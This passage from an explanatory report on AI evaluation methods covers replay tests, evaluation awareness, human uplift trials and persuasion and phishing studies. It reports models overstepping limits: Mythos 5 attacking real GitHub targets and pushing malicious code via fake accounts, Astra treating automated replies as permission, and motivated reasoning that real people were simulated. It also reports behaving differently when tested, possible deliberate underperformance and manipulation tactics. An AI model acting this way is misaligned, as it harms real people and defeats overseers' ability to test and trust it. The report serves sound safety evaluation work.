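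Anthropic used a similar method to study the July incident, restarting models from one point in the transcript. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This is far above the 21% of its original runs in which Mythos 5 took any unsanctioned action. A replay estimates how often the model attacks once it has reached a given situation, while the overall rate also depends on how often it gets there:

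overall rate ≥ P(model reaches the situation) × P(model attacks once there)

If one run in ten reached the situation and the model attacked in 83% of those runs, it would attack in that situation in 8.3% of all runs. The overall attack rate could be higher because the model might also attack in other situations.

After AISI clarified in the instructions that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the two older OpenAI models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A clear refusal might have stopped some of those attacks, and repeating the test with one would show how many.

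OpenAI's own tests put the models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In OpenAI's simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its Codex software, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings don't necessarily contradict AISI's, because a model can behave better on ordinary work and worse when it is stuck on a hard attack. Neither set of results alone is enough to judge which model stays within its limits more reliably.

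### How awareness of a test can bias the result

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results, because Astra may have acted differently after spotting signs of a simulation. Simulation awareness is a form of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer if it behaves well for the test, or more dangerous if it does harmful things it would otherwise avoid because it thinks no real person can get hurt. In a capability test, a model that recognises the test could also underperform on purpose.

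For propensity, a simple model shows both directions. Let q be the share of test runs in which the model thinks it is in a test. Let r₁ be its rate of bad behaviour when it thinks so, and r₀ its rate when it thinks the situation is real. Then:

measured rate = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀

bias = measured rate − r₀ = q × (r₁ − r₀)

Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of runs. If it misbehaves 30% of the time when it suspects one and 10% when it doesn't, the measured rate will be 26% instead of 10%. If those two rates are 5% and 20%, the measured rate will be 8% instead of 20%. To correct the result, the evaluator therefore has to know both how often the model suspects a test and how the suspicion changes its behaviour.

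Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for comments about being in a test. This takes little effort, but it misses anything the model doesn't write down. In tests of cheating on tasks, AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Evaluators also don't always have the full reasoning. Souly and colleagues had it for the three Anthropic models in their study but not for GPT-5.

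Evaluators can also ask the model whether a scenario is a test. This measures whether it can tell, but not whether it would have considered the possibility without being asked. Souly and colleagues analysed both models' ability to distinguish tests from deployment and their propensity to do so.

The most informative method is to vary the clues that the model is being tested and compare its behaviour. An evaluator might run the same task with a realistic project history and with an obviously artificial one. If the model attacks equally often in both, those clues probably had little effect on its decision.

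Removing every clue from a sandbox is difficult, so even an agent that cannot get out may learn a good deal about who is testing it. In April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

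### What the agents in July believed

AISI says it can't be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. In August, it described the evidence as mixed. Inside AI Policy cites one passage in the technical report where the models seemed to recognise that they were dealing with the real GitHub.

AISI then investigated using simulated copies of the original evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. According to the Indian Express, they gave the model a standard summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would cause harm. When they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test,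 the attack rate didn't fall. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. One sign was that it wrongly argued that targets were simulated but never made the opposite mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, although the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

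The experiments don't rule out another explanation, that the model may have disbelieved the edited summary because it noticed real signs of a simulation that it didn't mention. The targets in these copies were simulated, so its conclusion was correct even though its stated reasons were invalid. This explanation works less well for July, when the people were real and Mythos 5 attacked anyway. In either case, its answers to direct questions were a poor guide to what it would do.

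The July incident also shows a weakness in the simple model above, which assumes that an agent outside a test knows the situation is real. If an agent can mistake real people for simulated ones, it may behave outside tests as it does when it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions that the setting is simulated. Good behaviour calls for more caution, since a model may behave well only because it recognises the test.

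This problem already affects comparisons between models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Testing each newer model with stronger and weaker clues that it is being evaluated would help to settle this. If its attack rate rises as the clues disappear, awareness explains at least part of the improvement.

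## Trials with people who use the model

In nearly all the tests described so far, the model worked alone. In an uplift trial, people attempt the task, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare the two groups. This can reveal failures that a test of the model alone would miss, such as a novice asking the wrong question or ignoring a correct answer.

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials. The trials ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Seven of the 16 trials dealt with worst-case misuse.

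### Setting up a trial

The evaluator first decides what kind of attacker the participants will represent. Real attackers won't volunteer, so evaluators recruit students or professionals, whose motives and resources differ from an attacker's. Skill is easier to match. If the attacker is meant to be a beginner, the evaluator can exclude applicants with relevant training, because they might succeed without the model and so hide its effect.

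Results also depend on how skilled participants are with AI. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably get little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. Evaluators can recruit people who already use AI, or train everyone beforehand. A trial with untrained participants shows what such people could do with the model today, while training them first gives a better idea of what they could do a year or two after release. Another interviewee complained that people often confuse these two questions.

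The evaluator then assigns participants to the two arms at random, so that only chance can make one group more skilled than the other. In a small trial, chance can still put most of the skilled people in one arm. To prevent this, the evaluator can first sort participants by skill and then randomise within each skill level.

The measured uplift also depends on what the control arm may use. Most trials allow ordinary internet access, but search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so the evaluator has to turn those off or accept that the control arm uses some AI. Other trials give the control arm specialist software or human experts.

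Control participants can also break the rules. In a drug trial, they usually can't get the drug, but in an uplift trial they can open a chatbot in another tab. Researchers have responded with restricted laptops, blocked websites and separate schedules for the two arms. Some offer an amnesty afterwards, so that participants can admit to using AI and researchers can exclude their data. But if the participants who cheated were mostly those who were struggling, excluding them will make the control arm look too strong, so it is better to report the result with and without them. Paying for performance makes participants try harder, as a real attacker would, but also gives control participants a reason to cheat.

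The model has to stay the same as well. One interviewee noticed a model refusing more requests than before, apparently after an update. If a change like this went unnoticed during a three-month trial, early and late participants would have used different tools. Evaluators can ask the developer to keep a fixed version available.

Before collecting data, the evaluator should preregister the trial by recording the main outcome and the planned analysis, so that nobody can later pick the most striking outcome. The plan may be sensitive, so Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes to host a secure registry. Participants will know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how they work. The people scoring the answers don't need to know which participants had one, so the evaluator should hide this from them.

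### Three ways to express uplift

Suppose a share p₁ of the people with the model succeed at the task, and a share p₀ of the control arm do. Researchers compare the two shares using three measures. The names of these measures come from medicine, where "risk" means the chance of an outcome, which here is success.

risk difference = p₁ − p₀

risk ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

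The odds are the number of successes for each failure. In two invented trials, novices diagnose a failed cell culture, with 50 people in each arm.

| Invented trial | Control arm | With the model | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard case | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 20 points | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Easy case | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 20 points | 1.3 | 2.7 |

The risk ratio is the same as the uplift ratio U when performance is a success rate. The odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio, so reading an odds ratio of 2.7 as "2.7 times as likely to succeed" overstates the effect. The two ratios are close only when success is rare. Researchers still report odds ratios because logistic regression, a common statistical method, produces them while adjusting for differences between people and questions.

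The risk difference is the most useful measure for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. It needs a margin of error. In the hard case, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 38 percentage points, even with 100 people in the trial.

### RAND's cyber trial

AISI commissioned RAND to test whether chatbots help less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Some were novices and others had a technical background. Only half could use AI models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

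Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. It raised completion of the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

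The failures on the harder chains are more informative than the 18-point rise or the 13-point gap between the novice and technical groups. If those groups were the same size, each arm of each group had about 39 people, and the margin of error on a difference between arms would be roughly 20 points either way. An 18-point rise would then be compatible with no uplift or with nearly 40 points. The gap between the two groups would be even less certain, with a margin of about 28 points, so the trial only weakly suggests that novices gain more. On the harder chains, almost everyone failed in both arms, so the model can't have raised completion by much, at least for these people using these chatbots.

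Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming safety from a null result run an equivalence test. The evaluator decides in advance how much uplift would be acceptable, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. With a limit of 10 points, the novices' result on the easiest chain would fail this test, because the observed uplift was 18 points.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to keep going. If so, a chatbot might increase the number of people who attempt an attack as well as their chance of success. The trial can't measure the increase in attempts, because everyone in it had already agreed to try.

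Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither figure was statistically significant. Both figures compare only people who finished, so randomisation no longer guarantees that the groups with and without AI are alike. If AI allowed some slower people to finish who would otherwise have given up, the figures understate the time it saved.

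The models refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI access, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured what people could do using chatbots with safeguards on, and they might have gained more with the safeguards off.

### The same challenges with agents

After the trial, RAND gave the challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program in which Claude runs commands and writes code on a computer by itself. Sperisen and colleagues used it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung.

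The RAND team concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This may well be right, but the team didn't test it by giving the agents to novices. The operators were researchers who knew the challenges and could recognise a hung process. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had made earlier, so at least one target apparently still contained traces of a previous attack. This may explain some of the low cost.

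The second study used newer models and an agent instead of a chatbot, and people did far less of the work. The table shows which comparisons would separate the effect of the newer models from the effect of the agent.

| Models | Way of working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Person with a chatbot | Almost nobody completed the harder chains |
| 2025 | Agent | Needed to show what the agent adds to the older models |
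| 2026 | Person with a chatbot | Needed to show what the newer models add by themselves |
| 2026 | Agent | Every challenge solved in under an hour |

If the 2025 models could have solved the challenges as agents, RAND's trial missed a danger that already existed, because it tested the wrong way of using them. If they would have failed, the trial gave a fair picture of the danger at the time, and the models improved later. The third change could also be tested separately, by asking some novices to leave the agent running and others to check each step and redirect it. Close supervision might help a stuck agent, but a novice could also misdirect one that would have succeeded.

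A hacking contest gives some evidence on people who work with AI agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. In it, 120 teams of AI agents under human oversight and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams solved one or more, compared with 46% of the human teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' overall but 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team.

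This pattern fits RAND's hint that weaker participants gain more. However, the teams were not randomly assigned. People able to connect an agent to the contest may have been more skilled or committed than the average human team, so their lead can't be attributed entirely to AI.

### Novices on biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether models help beginners with biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, used eight sets of questions and tasks. One group could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers. The control group could use the internet but was told to avoid AI summaries in search results.

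Ten people, mostly with degrees in fields like English, psychology or film, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between using models and not using them, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer coding tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one condition. The time limits were generous, from 1.5 hours for a single virology question to 13 hours for the longest task.

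Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval they give, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. The two accuracy figures give an odds ratio of about 4 and a risk ratio, which compares the accuracies directly, of about 3.4. The gain of 12 percentage points is substantial, though people with models still got most questions wrong.

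The table shows some of the separate results, with dashes where there is no figure to compare.

| Test | Novices without models | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | 60.5% |
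| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |
| DNA fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

With models, the novices scored higher than the average expert on the virology and human pathogen tests but not on the molecular biology test. All three tests use all-or-nothing scoring, but Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer would need to become correct, and the people with models did better by that measure too.

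Of the eight sets, only the long virology design showed no overall gain from models. Participants in both arms received the key scientific paper, so much of the work a model could have done for them was already done. Novices with models did far better on two of the three ABC-Bench coding tasks, designing DNA fragments and programming a robot. On the third, screening evasion, everyone in both arms scored zero, although Claude Sonnet 4, working as an agent with tools, averaged 39% in tests by Liu and colleagues.

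The design leaves some doubt about the size of the uplift. Ten people produced nearly all the answers to the written questions, so the results depend heavily on who they were. Some participants had experience evaluating language models and may have got more out of them than ordinary beginners would. But someone who learned biology from a model could apply that knowledge later in the control condition, which would make the uplift look smaller.

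Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards barely hindered the participants, because 89.6% of those with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than if those participants had said they had no difficulty. Automated coding of participants' written comments flagged refusals for about 25% of people in the model condition and 22% in the control condition, where nobody should have been using a model. Either the coding was unreliable or some control participants broke the rules. In RAND's study, half of the AI users met a refusal, which suggests that safeguards do sometimes get in the way, though the tasks and models were different.

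### When the model does better without the person

On several tests, a model working alone did better than novices who could consult it. This may be because novices fail to get the model's best answers, in which case a trial understates what a practised user could achieve. Alternatively, tests of the model alone may overstate how much it helps a novice, because they give it a better description of the problem than a novice could write.

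The evidence from the biology study favours the first explanation. Participants received the full question, so they could have pasted it into a chatbot and submitted the reply. Instead, 83% tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to make of answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking is generally sensible, but people who can't judge an answer may replace a correct one with a wrong one.

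Part of the gap may also come from the researchers' choice of comparison. On most tests, the best model scored highest, but nobody could have known which model that was until the results were in. Participants spread their messages over many models, and the most popular, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received only a third of them. On the human pathogen test, novices with models did as well as the average model.

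Humanity's Last Exam is an apparent exception, since novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that back-and-forth conversation helps more on open-ended questions. But the study used only 18 questions from this exam, so 27.8% corresponds to five correct answers. The 95% interval would run from about 10% to 53%, and the best model's score is well within it. A few participants had also found exam questions online, and the researchers ended that part early.

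The biology study can't rule out the second explanation, because its participants didn't have to describe the problem themselves. A novice looking at a cloudy flask has no written question to paste into a chatbot. RAND's trial was closer to that situation, since participants had to work out what was happening on a network and what to ask about it. To tell whether they failed to get help that the chatbots could have given, an evaluator would also need to know how the same models performed alone on the same chains.

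Chat logs can help to explain why a participant submitted a wrong answer. If the correct answer appears in the log, the participant didn't recognise it. If it never appears, the evaluator can give the model an expert's description of the same problem. A correct reply would show that the model had the knowledge but the novice's messages didn't bring it out. Training might fix that if the novice left out something they could see, but not if only an expert would have noticed it.

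### The case for making uplift the central measure

Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT want developers to measure harmful uplift as routinely as they report benchmark scores. Their main reason is that companies have already defined the danger in terms of uplift. OpenAI, for example, has promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats. Benchmark scores can't establish this because they don't measure what people could do without the model or whether they can use its answers.

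They also want trials to report a second ratio for synergy, which shows whether the person and the model together do better than either alone:

S = performance of people with the model ÷ the better of people alone and the model alone

In the biology study, S was about 1.0 on the human pathogen test, using the average model, and about 0.5 on the molecular biology test. On the human pathogen test, novices scored much higher with the models than without them, but about the same as the models alone.

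Their review of public trials lists only nine results, four of them without a sample size. In Anthropic's trials, U for Claude Opus 4 was 2.5 on one task and about 1.8 on another, so one model's uplift can differ between tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, and give U of at least 5 as an example. That threshold wouldn't suit every task, because U can't reach 5 if more than 20% of the control arm succeeds, even if everyone using the model succeeds.

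The strongest objection is that models change faster than evaluators can run trials. Evaluators testing 2026 models have to recruit new participants, because those from 2025 have already seen the tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such work can take months to plan and run. RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026, and four weeks later its own retest had superseded the results.

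Vaccaro and colleagues accept that trials lag behind, and propose to forecast uplift from benchmark scores in between:

predicted U = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

Researchers would estimate the weights, β₁, β₂ and so on, from past trials, then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the forecast passed a set limit. Those estimates would be very uncertain because there are so few comparable trials. A deeper problem, suggested by RAND's retest, is that a formula based on people using chatbots could fail badly once people switch to agents, because the same benchmark score may then correspond to a different amount of uplift.

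Agents could also make the person less important. Anthropic expects that how dangerous cyberattackers are will increasingly depend on the software they build around a model, more than on the techniques they ask it for. If a user only has to state a goal and start the agent, people with the model will do about as well as the model alone. An evaluator could then run each new agent by itself and compare its results with those of an existing control arm, which would take days instead of months. RAND's retest already comes close to this.

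This shortcut works only where the agent can carry out the whole task. In a wet laboratory, someone still has to handle the materials. Even on a computer, someone has to set up the agent and notice when it has stopped making progress. Researchers did both in RAND's retest. A small trial could give novices a current agent and one of RAND's harder chains to check whether they can do the same.

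## Studies in which people are the model's target

Participants in an uplift trial want the model's help, but in studies of persuasion, fraud and manipulation they are the model's targets. Researchers therefore have to measure whether participants change a belief, make a payment or disclose a secret. They can't determine this from the model's text, because an expertly written phishing email, which poses as a legitimate message to get the reader to click a link or give up a password, may still fool nobody.

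### A ladder of outcomes

Researchers can measure five kinds of outcome. Going down the table, they come closer to real harm and usually become harder to measure.

| Outcome | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of a text | People score an email for how suspicious it looks | Whether they would act on it |
| Stated attitude change | People rate a policy before and after a conversation | Whether the change lasts |
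| Attitude change after a delay | The same people rate the policy again months later | Whether it affects what they do |
| A real choice with money at stake | People decide whether to give away part of a bonus | Larger sums and everyday distractions |
| Behaviour in the field | Employees receive a fake phishing email at work | What would happen after the click |

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) is a study of the first kind. One group rated three AI-written spear-phishing emails (phishing emails tailored to the recipient), and another group rated three real ones. The study did not test such emails on the people they target because that raises substantial ethical concerns. Ratings can show which of two emails looks more convincing, but people asked to judge an email are probably more alert than people going through their inbox.

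The most relevant outcome depends on the threat. A change of opinion that fades within a month may not affect an election six months away, but a fraudster needs the victim to believe the story only until the payment goes through.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers three of these outcomes in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or a model, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

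The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
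| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models shifted attitudes by about 13 points. Debaters who then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place improved by only 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

The chat format explains much of the AI's lead. Models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). An evaluator whose platform allowed only short, slow messages would have concluded that the same models were no better than experts.

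Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the number of factual claims a persuader makes, which correlated closely with persuasion across 13 groups of conversations. The number of accurate claims correlated less closely. The restriction cut the models' claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, but it also cut length and speed, so it can't show which of the three changes mattered.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. The estimated difference of 14.7 pence is fairly precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The paper's claim that AI was more than three times as effective is less certain,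 because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their policy attitudes, mostly after about ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much those participants gave.

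Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants merely saying what researchers wanted to hear. The 1.9 points that remained suggest that some of the change was sincere, but they don't show how much of the original 12.9-point change was.

### Measuring manipulation separately

Those models had instructions to persuade people with information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) instead tests manipulation, which it defines as changing someone's mind by undermining their ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. The Google DeepMind team tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. One group read one-sided information cards, a second talked to a model with a hidden goal, and a third talked to a model with both a hidden goal and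 instructions to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency.

Participants gave their views on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement before and after reading the cards or talking to the model. They then decided whether to commit part of a bonus. The table compares the cards with the model instructed to manipulate, using percentages calculated from the published counts and odds ratios. The "changed sides" columns cover only people who initially opposed the view that the cards or model promoted.

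| Subject | Changed sides: cards | Changed sides: model | Committed money: cards | Committed money: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

In all three subjects, the model had a smaller effect on money than on stated views, and the effect on money was statistically significant only for investments. Measuring only stated views would have suggested a greater danger in each.

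The choice of control also affects the results. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and changed more minds than the other cards, which left the model less room to improve on them. The control conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study didn't argue for anything, so the two studies' effect sizes aren't comparable.

Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. These appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions usually had similar effects on people, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. Counting tactics takes far fewer resources than measuring their effect, but it was a poor substitute here. The count is also uncertain, because the model that did the counting agreed with human judges on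 only 57% of a set of difficult cases.

### Phishing in the field

Phishing researchers can measure behaviour in the field because many organisations already send their staff fake phishing emails as training. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 people through a university's training programme. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails that a model had personalised with public information, and 24.2% for emails that people had personalised. The gain over generic emails was similar whether a person or a model had written the generic ones, which suggests that the gain came from personalisation rather than better prose.

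A model can be dangerous even if people are better at the task, because it can be cheaper. Using a model to personalise an email cost about $0.03, or $0.30 per click at a 10% click rate. A person earning $12 an hour and spending ten minutes on each email would cost $2 per email and more than $8 per click. Czybik and colleagues used freely available models on their own machines and regard their result as a lower bound. They measured only clicks, and some people who click would stop before entering a password.

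Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found much higher click rates in a smaller study, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. The rate was 54% for both emails by human experts and fully automated ones, against 12% for a control group. The study split 101 participants into four groups of about 25, so the margin of error on the difference between AI and experts is roughly 28 points either way, and the identical rates are weak evidence that the two are equally good. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the control emails were scams from online databases. The rise from 12% to 54% therefore combines the effects of personalisation and better writing.

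The participants, models and emails all differed between the studies, so any of them could explain the gap between 54% and 10%. Even field results may not carry over to another organisation. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI-written emails had click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies.

Researchers need to say whether a click rate counts people or emails. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), 12 of 108 older volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. The volunteers had received 268 emails in total, so the rate per email was 4.5%.

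### A week-long relationship

Most of these studies use one conversation or a few emails, but some frauds depend on trust built over weeks. In a romance scam, for example, a criminal befriends someone online before asking for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) simulated this scam over seven days. Each participant texted two partners, unaware that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of participants, compared with 18% for the human partners. Participants also reported trusting the agent more.

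Only 22 of the 32 people who enrolled finished the study, so these percentages represent about ten and four people. The gap would be statistically significant under an exact test only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the agent. The human and the agent also recommended different apps, for different reasons.

The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat, so the study may overstate AI's advantage over criminals. It is still better evidence about long frauds than a study of ten-minute conversations, because the agent had to stay believable for a week.

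### When a second model plays the victim

Evaluators can replace the person with a simulated target, a second model told to play, for example, a poorly informed but stubborn voter. They can then run thousands of conversations without deceiving anyone. Akbulut and colleagues note that they could also give the persuading model more aggressive instructions than would be acceptable with real people.

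Simulations need checking against conversations with real people. The model used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of responses to simulated people when instructed to, and in 22.3% when it had only the hidden goal. Both figures are more than twice those from the human conversations. The simulation correctly showed more manipulation when the model had instructions, but it would have greatly overstated how often real people encountered manipulation.

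A simulation that exaggerates effects can still be useful for screening. Suppose three models shift people's attitudes by 4, 8 and 12 points and shift simulated targets by 10, 20 and 30. An evaluator could still use the simulation to identify the most persuasive model. But if the third model shifted simulated targets by only 5 points, the evaluator might discard it, even though it was the model that most needed a human trial.

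Comparing beliefs during a conversation is a stricter check on a simulated target than comparing only the final result. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) collects belief reports from people and simulated targets over several turns. On its measure of human-likeness, a human reference scored 80 and models with ordinary role-play instructions scored 64. A target built around a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that each new message updates, scored 81. This is promising, but a target that matches people's reactions to today's models may not match their reactions to a new tactic.

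*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) allows a direct comparison between persuading a program and persuading people. Models first tried to persuade a "rational bot" programmed with fixed preferences, and then people who were told to adopt the same kind of preferences. The drawback is that people may give up assigned preferences more easily than their own convictions.

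Simulated targets have no savings or reputation to lose. A developer who trains a model against them may also produce one that exploits the simulation's quirks but has little effect on people.

### How ethical limits affect the results

Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in an experiment isn't defensible, so they looked for small, harmless substitutes. Even these required deception. Participants thought they were donating to real non-profits, but the researchers had invented them and barred participants from leaving the browser window to check. Afterwards, participants had to watch a video explaining the deception and pass a quiz on it.

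The ethics board for the romance study allowed researchers to hide that a partner was an AI because the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, telling participants would have ruined the experiment, and no alternative without deception would have worked. The researchers had to debrief participants immediately and let them delete their data. They also banned links and images, reviewed the chats twice a day and had rules for stopping early.

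Debriefing makes it harder to measure lasting effects. If researchers correct a false belief straight after the conversation, a survey six months later measures the combined effect of the conversation and the correction. Waiting until after the survey to correct it avoids this problem but leaves people misled for six months.

These limits and other features of the studies can bias the results in either direction. The table gives the likely direction of each bias, though few studies have measured it.

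| Feature of the study | Likely effect on the result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for taking part in a conversation | Raises it | Elsewhere, people can ignore the message |
| Excluding people who don't engage | Raises it | Real targets include them |
| A wish to please the researchers | Raises it | People may report more change than they feel |
| Bonuses of a few pounds | Raises it | People part with a small windfall more easily than savings |
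| Knowing that the study is about emails | Lowers it | Volunteers look out for suspicious messages |
| Limits on threats and on choosing vulnerable people | Lowers it | Criminals have no such limits |
| A single conversation | Lowers it | Trust has little time to grow |

Some design choices affect only the comparison with humans. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. This kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but it may also have slowed the humans down and widened the model's lead.

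Evaluators can't assume that these biases cancel out, but they can measure some of them. They could offer a randomly chosen half of the participants a £20 bonus instead of £1 and see whether the model still persuades them to give away as large a share. To test the effect of suspicion, they could tell some volunteers that the study is about email and others that it is about online habits in general, then compare the click rates.

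## Trials in a physical laboratory

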